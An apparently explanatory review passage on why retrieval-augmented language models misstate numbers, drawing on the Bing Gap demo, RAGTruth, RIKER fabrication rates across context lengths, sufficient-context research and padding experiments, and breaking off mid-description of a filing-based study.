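# How excess retrieved text and dense figures lead language models to misstate numbers

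## Retrieved passages, and the ways a figure comes out wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, to answer questions from a collection of documents. A search program picks out passages that seem relevant, and the model receives them in its prompt with the question. Firms use RAG on company filings, product manuals and internal policies, which a model's training covers poorly or not at all. RAG makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and a wrong number is easy to miss because it looks much like a right one. The wrong number may appear in none of the passages, or it may come from them but belong to another year, another row of a table or another company. Both errors plausibly happen more often when the prompt contains a lot of text or many numbers.

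### The Bing demonstration

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked it for the main points of the clothing retailer Gap's third-quarter earnings release, and then for a table comparing Gap with a competitor, Lululemon. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reported that several of the numbers on screen were wrong. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, had found the errors. The AI Incident Database's copy of Brereton's post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), quotes the chatbot line by line. Gap's release (Gap Inc., 2022) gives the correct figures. Its "adjusted" figures leave out one-off items such as a write-down on the company's Yeezy line.

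| Figure for Gap | Bing's answer | Gap's release |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin, adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Diluted earnings per share, adjusted | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Cash and cash equivalents | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |

The 37.4% is a real figure that Bing mislabeled. South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a reprint of a CNBC report, confirms that neither the 5.9% nor the $0.42 appears in Gap's release. Bing also announced sales growth "in the low double digits", although Gap expected sales to fall in the next quarter. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during a preview period.

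Brereton also confused two figures while looking for mix-ups. The post gives the adjusted fall in merchandise margin as 480 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In Gap's release, 480 is the unadjusted figure and 370, the number Bing gave, is the adjusted one. Gap prints most of its headline results in such pairs, a line or two apart.

The demonstration used one earnings release, then two, so it illustrates the errors but doesn't provide evidence about the effect of too much text. The model also may not have invented the missing numbers. Brereton acknowledged that Bing's forecast might have come from a separate document, and the same could be true of the 5.9%.

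### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits every document into passages. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post from the AI company Anthropic, puts these at no more than a few hundred tokens each. (A token, the unit in which a model reads and writes, is a short word, part of a longer one, or a group of digits.) A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors.

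The system also turns each question into a vector, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Designers call the number of passages sent to the model k, and the passages themselves the "top k". Many systems also run a keyword search, because a passage can be close in meaning to the question without containing the exact string it asks about. Anthropic gives the example of a query for "Error code TS-999", for which an embedding search may return passages about error codes in general. Company names and years cause the same problem. Some systems then re-score the candidates with another model and keep the highest-scoring ones.

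The program now builds the prompt, usually from some instructions, then the k passages, then the question. The model processes the prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. It therefore produces a figure such as $4.04 billion over several steps, and nothing in the basic procedure forces the digits to match those in a passage. When the prompt contains the right passage, a likely continuation is usually correct, but it can still be wrong.

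OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a service that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, gives a default of up to 20 passages of 800 tokens each, within a budget of 16,000 tokens. The default for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 passages. Neighbouring passages shared 400 tokens, which OpenAI's *Vector Stores* also lists as the default overlap. Most sentences in a long document therefore appear in two passages, and one may include a table's heading while the other lacks it. The manual's worked example is an assistant that answers questions about companies' financial statements, but its list of missing features included filtering by label before the search, the obvious way to keep one company's filings out of the results for a question about another.

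Designers raise k, the number of retrieved passages given to the model, because a larger k can make the passage with the answer more likely to be included and never less likely. A question that compares two years may need two passages, and both must be retrieved. The model can hardly answer correctly without a passage it needs, while an extra passage looks harmless. Even with k at 20, the standard search in Anthropic's tests missed 5.7% of the relevant material. Anthropic tried k at 5, 10 and 20 and found 20 the best, though it warned that extra information can distract a model. This is weak evidence that a larger k improved the answers, because the published measure is the share of relevant material that the search misses, which cannot rise as k grows. For collections under 200,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends skipping the search and putting everything in the prompt.

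### Five errors in one small table

Suppose the passages in the prompt contain these results for two invented companies, in millions of dollars.

| | Revenue 2023 | Revenue 2024 | Profit 2023 | Profit 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 412 | 457 | 38 | 52 |
| Birch | 389 | 431 | 41 | 35 |

A user asks for Alder's revenue and profit in 2024 and for the growth in revenue. The correct figures are $457 million in revenue, $52 million in profit and 10.9% revenue growth, since (457 − 412) / 412 = 0.109.

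A model that gives the revenue as $468 million has fabricated the figure, because 468 is not in the table and no sensible calculation from the table produces it. Later studies count such fabrications in prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

If the answer is $431 million, the figure is misattributed, because it is Birch's revenue. An answer of $412 million is also misattributed, because that was Alder's revenue the year before. Both figures appear in the passages, so a checker who only looks for the number there will miss the error. This kind of error can occur with very little text. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the errors, includes a case with only three passages in the prompt. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are recommended between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and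 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures.

An altered figure is the right value copied wrongly. If the correct figure is $457 million, the model might write $475 million, with two digits swapped, or $457 billion, with the wrong unit. Such errors can overlap with fabrication and misattribution. A reader who sees only the output can't tell whether 475 is a bad copy of 457 or an invention, and a count of fabricated figures will normally include it. The figure in billions also fits the definition of misattribution, because its digits appear in the table under another unit.

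Models can also miscalculate from correct inputs. A model that reports growth of 9.8% has found both revenues and the difference between them, but has divided that difference by 457 instead of 412.

Finally, the answer may omit a value, for example by giving revenue and growth but not profit. This error shows up in tests on long tables.

*Hallucination Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which the input can neither confirm nor refute. It also distinguishes factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the context and the user's instructions). *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict standard of faithfulness, under which a correct number learned in training still fails if the passages lack it. By that standard, four of the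 five kinds of error are hallucinations, namely fabricated, misattributed, altered and miscalculated figures. In the example they are intrinsic, because the table states or implies the right value. Had the table stopped at 2023, the invented $468 million would have been extrinsic. Omitting the profit is not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing, but stating that the passages give no profit would be one. A detector that splits an answer into claims and checks each of them, as Yu and colleagues' does, therefore has nothing to check where a value is missing.

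A wrong figure also does not show which step caused the error. For example, if the search returned only Alder's 2023 report, the model lacked the passage it needed and should have abstained instead of answering $412 million. If the prompt contained the figures for both years, the search worked and the model chose the wrong one. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing retrieval-based systems, uses this distinction in its error categories. In a retriever error, a sound query fails to bring back the evidence, while in a search error, the query is misdirected from the start. In a reasoning error, the model answers wrongly despite having sufficient evidence. Each failure is classified by the earliest step that made the result wrong.

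In practice, errors are harder to sort by cause. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) warns that causes are difficult to trace, and that earlier lists of errors, which were based on simple systems, missed whole classes that arise before the model writes anything. Some of these errors begin when the system splits a document into passages. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a passage that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter," which names neither the company nor the quarter. The search may well retrieve this passage, and the model may then attribute the 3% to the wrong company. This looks like a misreading, but the information was lost when the system split the document.

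### The first observations

A test of whether surplus text causes wrong figures should keep the right passage in the prompt and vary only the rest. In the early collections, researchers instead recorded what ordinary systems produced and looked for causes afterwards.

Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DELUCIONQA*, asked ChatGPT 913 questions about the manual of a Jeep pickup truck, supplying passages from four search methods. Crowd workers checked every sentence of 2,038 answers against the passages and found that 738 answers contained at least one unsupported sentence. The paper lists "excessive retrieval results" among the causes, along with insufficient results and the model's reliance on what it had learned in training. It illustrates the effect of excess text with case studies. Asked what an emission inspection checks, ChatGPT answered correctly but added an invented last sentence,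 apparently prompted by unrelated text about a warning light. With a different search method, and different surplus text, it invented a different ending. In the one case where the error was a number, retrieving more text helped. With too little text, ChatGPT put the range of the key fob at up to several hundred feet. With 25 sentences, only 2 of them relevant, it gave the correct 66 feet.

The hallucination rates in the same collection do not support the claim that excess text causes hallucination either. Answers based on the top three passages had the longest contexts, averaging 421 tokens, and the lowest share of hallucinated answers, 23.2%. Answers based on the single best passage averaged 162 tokens of context and had a share of 28.9%, with the same type of instructions to the model. But Sadat and colleagues had removed every case with more than 40 sentences of context, because a preliminary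 study had shown that such contexts hurt the answers. This left 258 answers in the top-three group and 574 in the single-passage group, and it excluded the cases in which excess text should do the most damage.

RAGTruth is larger, with 17,790 answers by six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Niu and colleagues split each task's answers into three equal groups by context length and counted the hallucinated spans per answer.

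| Task | Shortest contexts | Middle | Longest contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Question answering | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.49 |

Only the news summaries got worse as the context got longer. Niu and colleagues suggest that the other two tasks had more structured contexts, so extra length didn't make them much harder. The choice of articles may also explain the decline. The articles came from two sources, and the recent ones were all too short for the longest group, which contained only older CNN and Daily Mail stories. Longer articles may also have led to longer summaries, and longer answers generally contained more errors. No context in the collection exceeded 1,800 words, so we can infer little from the flat results for the other tasks about prompts many times that size.

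These counts turned out to be too low. Yu and colleagues had a language model re-examine 2,675 of the RAGTruth answers, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 on which it disagreed with the original annotators. They added 3,540 hallucinated spans, of which 900 (25%) were numeric or logical inconsistencies. In one news story an illness had struck 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew; the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators did not mark the error. The category includes faulty logic as well as faulty numbers, so at most 900 of the added spans in it are wrong figures. If annotators miss more errors when they check longer articles, the true rise with length is steeper than the 0.29 to 0.44 in the table above, but Yu and colleagues did not break down the added spans by context length.

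## Invented answers at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens

RAGTruth's longest contexts stopped at 1,800 words, a small fraction of what current models accept. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on prompts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, counting how often each model answered questions that had no answer in the prompt. Most models did so more often on longer prompts, though the test's design leaves it unclear how much of the rise comes from length. Roig writes that fabrication "rises steeply with context length, nearly tripling at 128K", but that near-tripling happened in one model, the best one, and the increases in the others were usually much smaller.

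### A database first, then the documents

The test, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), comes from an earlier study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). Roig starts with the answers, whereas most test-makers start with existing documents and pay people to work out the answers. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, amounts and dates, then writes documents from it using templates, without a language model. The documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across all three, so the agent who closes a lease may also write a field report about it and receive an evaluation. Because every fact is in the database, a program can mark the answers of the model being tested. A new random seed produces a new collection that no model can have seen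 in training.

RIKER puts the whole document collection in the model's prompt, with no search step. The 2025 study used 110 documents at 32,000 tokens, 369 at 128,000 and 637 at 200,000. Each document averages roughly 300 tokens, about the size of a passage in a RAG system. The test therefore resembles a RAG system that retrieves a very large number of passages and always includes the relevant ones.

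The questions come in twelve levels. Those in levels 1 to 4 each concern a single document and ask for a monthly rent, the length of a lease given its start and end dates, a pet deposit that only some leases mention, or an answer that depends on several conditions in the same document. Roig calls accuracy on these questions *grounding*. Levels 5 to 10 require several documents, for example to count a lessor's leases, add up their rents or find the latest end date. Roig calls accuracy on these questions *aggregation* and keeps it separate from the hallucination measures because a wrong total can come from a missed document or a bad sum.

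The questions at levels 11 and 12 are the probes. A level 11 question asks about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The program takes the name from the same pool as the names in the documents, so it looks plausible. A level 12 question asks for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct answer is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. *Fabrication* is the share of probes that the model gets wrong.

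RIKER's fabrication rate is best read as how often a model answers when it should abstain, so "fabrication" is a little too strong a word. If a model is asked for a missing pet deposit and gives the deposit from another lease, RIKER scores that answer exactly as it scores a made-up number. Many of the answers are also names or dates. The rate doesn't measure how often models misquote figures that are present, since a wrong rent for a real lease lowers the grounding score instead. Some RIKER questions also include a formatting instruction such as "Reply with only the number". If the questions about missing facts include it too, it discourages models from answering "Unknown".

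### What happened as the prompts grew

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures, often on more than one make of hardware, and reported the lowest fabrication rate that each model reached under any of these conditions. A selection of these best-case rates, in percent:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
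| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

"Nearly tripling" describes GLM 4.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19%. These percentages fit 12 wrong answers out of 1,008 at the shorter length and 46 out of 1,440 at the longer one, which would mean 126 and 180 probes, each asked eight times. Twelve wrong answers could come from as few as two probes. The starting rate also depends on the test conditions. It was 1.88% at the temperature and on the hardware that gave GLM 4.5 its best overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and a rise from 1.88% to 3.19% is well short of doubling.

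Twenty-six models were tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the best-case rate of invented answers rose in 19 of them and fell in 7, and the median change was an increase of about 3.8 percentage points. Roig names three models whose rates fell and notes that all three performed poorly overall. Poor performance can't fully explain the decreases, because GLM 4.7's rate also fell, from 16.27% to 10.42%, and it ranked seventh of the 26 in overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens.

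The results at 200,000 tokens are more consistent. All 11 models tested at that length fabricated more than they had at 32,000, with a median rise of 9.6 points, although Qwen3 4B rose by only 0.7. Roig's statement that no model stayed below 10% at this length is correct but depends heavily on which models could be tested. Nine of the 11 were already above 10% at 32,000 tokens. Of the seven models that had been below 10%, only GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next could accept the longest prompt, and Qwen3 Next exceeded 10% by just a quarter of a point. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, could not accept a prompt that long.

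GLM 4.6 differs from the other models in that its performance as a whole breaks down near the top of its context range. At 200,000 tokens it invented answers to more than two-thirds of the probes and found only 58% of the facts that were in the documents. The 2025 study, which used different questions, recorded a similar collapse, with a fabrication rate of 78.6%. This is the best-replicated effect of length in either study.

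For a typical model, the published scores don't support Roig's further claim that rising fabrication drives much of the loss of overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points. The scores at 32,000 tokens fit a set of questions in which about a third were probes. If the longer set had a similar mix, a rise of 3.8 points in fabrication would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Most of the loss must then have come from questions whose answers were in the prompt, especially those that needed several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's grounding score fell from 92.86% at 32,000 tokens to 81.71% at 200,000, while its aggregation score fell from 93.07% to 60.70%. These fabrication rates therefore understate the risk of a wrong total when someone asks such a system to add up the rent across a portfolio.

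### More documents, different probes

In the 2025 study, the longer prompts also contained more records of the same kind. The collection grew from 10 leases to 60 and from 44 field reports to 381, so a question about a tenant who doesn't exist had many more real tenants around it, any of whom could supply a plausible wrong answer. RIKER can't show whether the extra tokens or the extra look-alike records made the models do worse.

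The probes also changed with length. Each length had its own documents and questions, which were the same for every model tested at that length. A slightly harder set of probes at 128,000 tokens would therefore raise many of the 26 rates together, so the count of 19 rises against 7 falls is weaker evidence than 26 independent trials would be. In the 2025 study, fabrication rates varied with the choice of probes even when the documents stayed the same. Roig put four different sets of 150 probes to ten models, and Qwen3 235B's rate ranged from 11.2% on one set to 18.5% on another. That 7.3-point gap is nearly twice the median change with length. Some models varied less, and GLM 4.5's rate changed by only about 1.4 points.

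Qwen3 Next's results show how too few probes can distort a rate. In the 2026 study it was the most stable of the good models, with its rate of invented answers rising from 7.04% to 10.25%. In the 2025 study its rates were 40.9%, 9.6% and 15.2%, which would mean that longer prompts made it much more reliable. Roig suspected that the small number of questions at 32,000 tokens explained this, and the counts support him. About a tenth of the 110 questions were probes, so the 40.9% comes from about 11 probes, each asked eight times, and a single probe that the model always gets wrong adds about nine points to the rate.

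Qwen3 Next's rate on the four larger sets was 19.9%, so the small set accounts for about half of the strange 40.9%. One table in the study gives the length of the prompts in these larger sets as 32,000 tokens and the text gives it as 128,000, but the number of tokens used per question fits the shorter length. The remaining gap, from 19.9% down to the later study's 7.04%, is larger than a difference in temperature usually explains. The later study's probes may have been easier for this model, though Llama 3.1 70B did worse on them, at 49.50% against 38.8%.

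Changes in fabrication were much more mixed in the 2025 study than in the later one. Of 24 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 13 fabricated more at the longer length and 11 fabricated less, one of them only slightly. The 32,000-token figures are unreliable. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, where the 2025 study had more probes, 9 of 11 models fabricated more, the same count as in the later study. Together, the two studies make a rise towards 200,000 tokens fairly likely for most open-weight models of this generation. The evidence for a general rise between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is weaker, and the size of the rise for any one model is uncertain by several points.

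### Finding what is there and declining what is not

Fabrication rates usually differ far more between models than between context lengths. At 32,000 tokens, the best-case rates range from 1.19% to 78.27%, with a median of about 25%.

A model's skill at finding facts is a poor guide to how often it invents answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 49.50% of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air answered almost the same share of questions correctly, 91.47%, and invented answers to 3.37% of the probes. A company that chose between them using only answerable questions would see little difference, because such a test doesn't penalize a model that never abstains.

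Model size doesn't reliably predict how often a model invents answers either. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost six times as many parameters as the 70B model, still failed on 26.51% of the probes. Rates cluster more by family, with the GLM and MiniMax models mostly low and the Llama 3 models high. Roig infers that developers of the low-rate families trained them to resist fabrication, which is plausible, but the study did not compare training methods.

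Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, mattered less. At 0 the system always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. Engineers often choose 0 for factual work. Roig compared 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, found that a temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them (53%), and concluded that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models. But the comparison sets three higher temperatures (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) against one. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about three-quarters of the time, so 53%, if anything, favours 0.

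Looping is a stronger reason to avoid a temperature of 0 than invented answers are. At long context lengths, some models fell into loops and generated text until they hit the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.05% of its responses with the temperature at 0 and in 2.05% at 1.0.

### Relevant text that does not contain the answer

RIKER shows that models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't show why. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a likely cause: text on the right subject can lead a model to answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer.

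They define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it supports a plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question is about a birthplace. It need not be true, so a judge can label a context without knowing the correct answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, but one explaining that the error appears when someone mistypes an address is insufficient, even though it is on the subject and could easily rank high in a search. Every RIKER prompt is also insufficient for its probes, because its hundreds of documents are on the right subject but don't contain the answers.

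Joren and colleagues compared models with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. These drops are partly desirable, because a model should answer when the retrieved text contains the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from questions about recent facts, where 77.4% of the retrieved contexts were sufficient to answer the question, so most of its new answers were ones it should have attempted.

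More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open-weight model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the supplied text fell short, and those may well be harder. But harder questions alone can't easily explain a 56-point gap.

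In a smaller set of 115 examples, people labelled 52 as having insufficient context. On those 52, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. All three abstained on at least half of them. With sufficient context, Gemini was wrong 14.3% of the time, Claude 3.2% and GPT-4o 12.7%, so better retrieval would have removed many of the errors but not all.

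Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence. They did not test this directly, and they cut the contexts in their main analysis to 6,000 tokens, so their work doesn't show that a lot of inadequate text is worse than a little. It does explain how raising k can backfire. If the collection lacks the passage with the answer, every additional passage is inadequate text, and a system that would have said "I don't know" without retrieved text may now produce a number.

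A second model can check whether the context is sufficient to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched the human labels in 93% of the 115 cases. But refusing every question with insufficient context would lose correct answers. The leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases on the larger question sets, sometimes by guessing between yes and no and sometimes by supplying a missing step from memory. Joren and colleagues instead fed the sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence into a simple statistical model that predicts whether an answer will be wrong, and withheld the riskiest answers. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Training two small models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

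### Closed models and the choice of generator

Roig's results don't cover closed models, meaning those that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer only as a service. Tests of what such models recall without documents don't show how accurately they use documents, because a model may do poorly at one and well at the other.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compares open and closed models on supplied text. It introduces FaithJudge, in which a language model grades summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data, guided by examples that people have annotated for hallucination. In the selected results in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), two closed models had the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%. Open and closed models are mixed in the rest of the ranking. DeepSeek's open-weight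 R1 had a rate of 9.78%, lower than GPT-4.1's 11.94%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 16.05% was about the same as Llama 3.3 70B's 16.44%. All of these models now have successors, so the rates are of little use for choosing a model today.

More recent evidence comes from law. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed eight RAG systems built from two search methods and four generators, the models that write the answers. BM25 is a keyword search and E5 an embedding search. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counts as hallucinated if at least one claim in it contradicts the evidence or lacks support there. The percentages of hallucinated answers were:

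| Generator | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

Within each column, the search method and questions are the same, so the large differences come from the generators. With keyword search on the civil code, replacing Llama with GPT-5 cut the share of hallucinated answers from 45.8% to 8.3%. No generator was best in every column. GPT-5 did best with keyword search on the civil code, but with embedding search it did worse than both GPT-4 and the much older Mixtral on both laws.

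Part of this may be verbosity, since an answer with more claims has more chances to include a bad one. With embedding search on the GDPR, GPT-5 made 9.5 claims per answer and Mixtral made 6.0. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5's share of bad claims was also slightly higher, at 5.6% against 4.7%. Most of GPT-5's bad claims there were unsupported but did not contradict the law. Contradictions appeared in 5.3% of its answers, the lowest share for any of the eight systems on the GDPR.

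Das and colleagues tested legal claims rather than figures and did not vary how much text the systems retrieved, so their study doesn't show the effect of length. It does include questions with a false premise, which closely resemble RIKER's probes. One asks how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. The main set has only 13 such questions, but a legal expert wrote another 142 questions, which include many more with false premises. On the expert's false-premise questions about the civil code, with embedding search, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 54.8% of its answers, GPT-5 in 38.7% and GPT-4 in 6.5%. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4 on false-premise questions in the other three combinations of law and search method.

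## Longer prompts and more documents with the evidence held fixed

RIKER's longer prompts also held more look-alike records, as do longer prompts in a working RAG system. Suppose a designer raises k from 5 passages to 20, at 800 tokens each. The prompt grows from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, and the model has four times as many separate documents to read. The 15 new passages also resemble the question, because the search selected them for that. The passage with the answer may end up farther from the question. If the model then gives a wrong revenue figure, any of these changes could be responsible.

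An experimenter can separate the effects of length, document count and content by keeping the same evidence in every prompt and changing only the text around it. Padding the prompt with text that couldn't be mistaken for the evidence tests length. Dividing a fixed number of tokens among more or fewer documents tests document count, and replacing unrelated documents with similar ones of the same length tests content. In practice, it is hard to change one of these without changing another.

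### Padding with blank space

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by putting the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between them. In the simplest task, the evidence was a list of 50 variables with their values, and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval).

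In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked two open-weight models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B still recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the adding task, its accuracy fell by 59 points from a baseline of 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8 points.

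Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the adding task at 30,000 spaces, and Mistral 7B lost 30 points on the mathematics problems. Finally, they masked the filler, which means that the model could not draw on those tokens at all. It then worked from exactly the same text as in the short prompt, except that the evidence and the question sat thousands of positions apart. Accuracy, in percent, still fell:

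| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three values | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama, exam questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, adding three values | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
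| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

After masking, the long prompt differs from the short one only in the distance between evidence and question. To control for distance, Du and colleagues moved the spaces to the front, so that the question came directly after the evidence. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. But the models could attend to the spaces again in this version, so no single test removed both the filler's influence and the distance.

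Together, the two tests are fairly strong evidence that length by itself hurts these two models. How much it would hurt them in ordinary use is less clear, because ordinary prompts rarely contain a run of 30,000 spaces. Llama also lost more on the programming task with the filler masked (50 points) than with the spaces visible (19.4 points). That is hard to explain if masking only removes a distraction, so some of the loss may come from how unusual the input is.

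Three closed models did better with spaces as filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three values correctly in every trial at every length. On the mathematics problems with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the four-option exam questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, so Claude was probably failing to give an answer in the expected form, and the drop is weak evidence about its reasoning. On the addition task, which is the closest to reading figures off a page, length had a large effect on the two smaller models and none on two of the bigger ones.

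### Twenty documents or three, at the same length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, kept the number of tokens constant and varied the number of documents. They used MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that each need facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. Their example question is what the average summer temperature is in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. To answer it, the model has to connect the Olympics to St. Louis, St. Louis to Missouri, and Missouri to 75°F.

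Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors that a search returned for the same question. Levy and colleagues reduced these to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the paragraphs needed to answer the question. Each time they removed distractors, they kept the prompt the same length by extending the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages. They also kept the needed facts in similar positions.

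Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B did better with fewer documents, with gains of up to about 10% over the full set. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. The smaller Llama and Gemma models also did better with fewer documents, but the effect was weaker. Qwen2's scores barely changed with the number of documents and were slightly higher at 8 and 10. No model scored above 0.05 without documents, so memory can't explain much of these results.

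Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long prompt. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because removing documents also changed what the prompt was about. The 20-document version is full of paragraphs that a search picked for their similarity to the question. The shortest list is padded with other text from the pages that hold the answer, which nobody chose for that similarity.

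A further test by the same researchers suggests that the kind of distractor matters a good deal. When they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the large models improved as the number of documents went up. A high document count therefore can't be harmful in itself, at least up to 20. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test with 270 questions, is consistent with this, since similar documents reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than unrelated ones of equal length, though the difference was small.

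Levy and colleagues also gave the models only the needed paragraphs. The models scored well above their results with surplus text, with Qwen2 72B reaching 0.61 and Llama 70B reaching 0.44. Even Qwen2, which wasn't hurt by how the surplus text was divided up, did better without it.

### A risk disclosure in a long filing

Both of these studies score a model's answers against known correct ones. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured something else as well, namely whether a fact in a company filing affects a model's investment advice. They took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one paragraph of bad news for each, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company is close to breaching, with specific amounts. For comparison, they wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length. The influence of the disclosure at a prompt length L is

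influence(L) = D(disclosure, L) − average of D(neutral 1, L) to D(neutral 5, L),

where D is the model's probability of recommending a sale. Liu and Liu condensed the company's own material into a short filing that stayed the same throughout, and lengthened the prompt from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal text that had nothing to do with the company. A careful analyst would have no reason to change the recommendation because of it.

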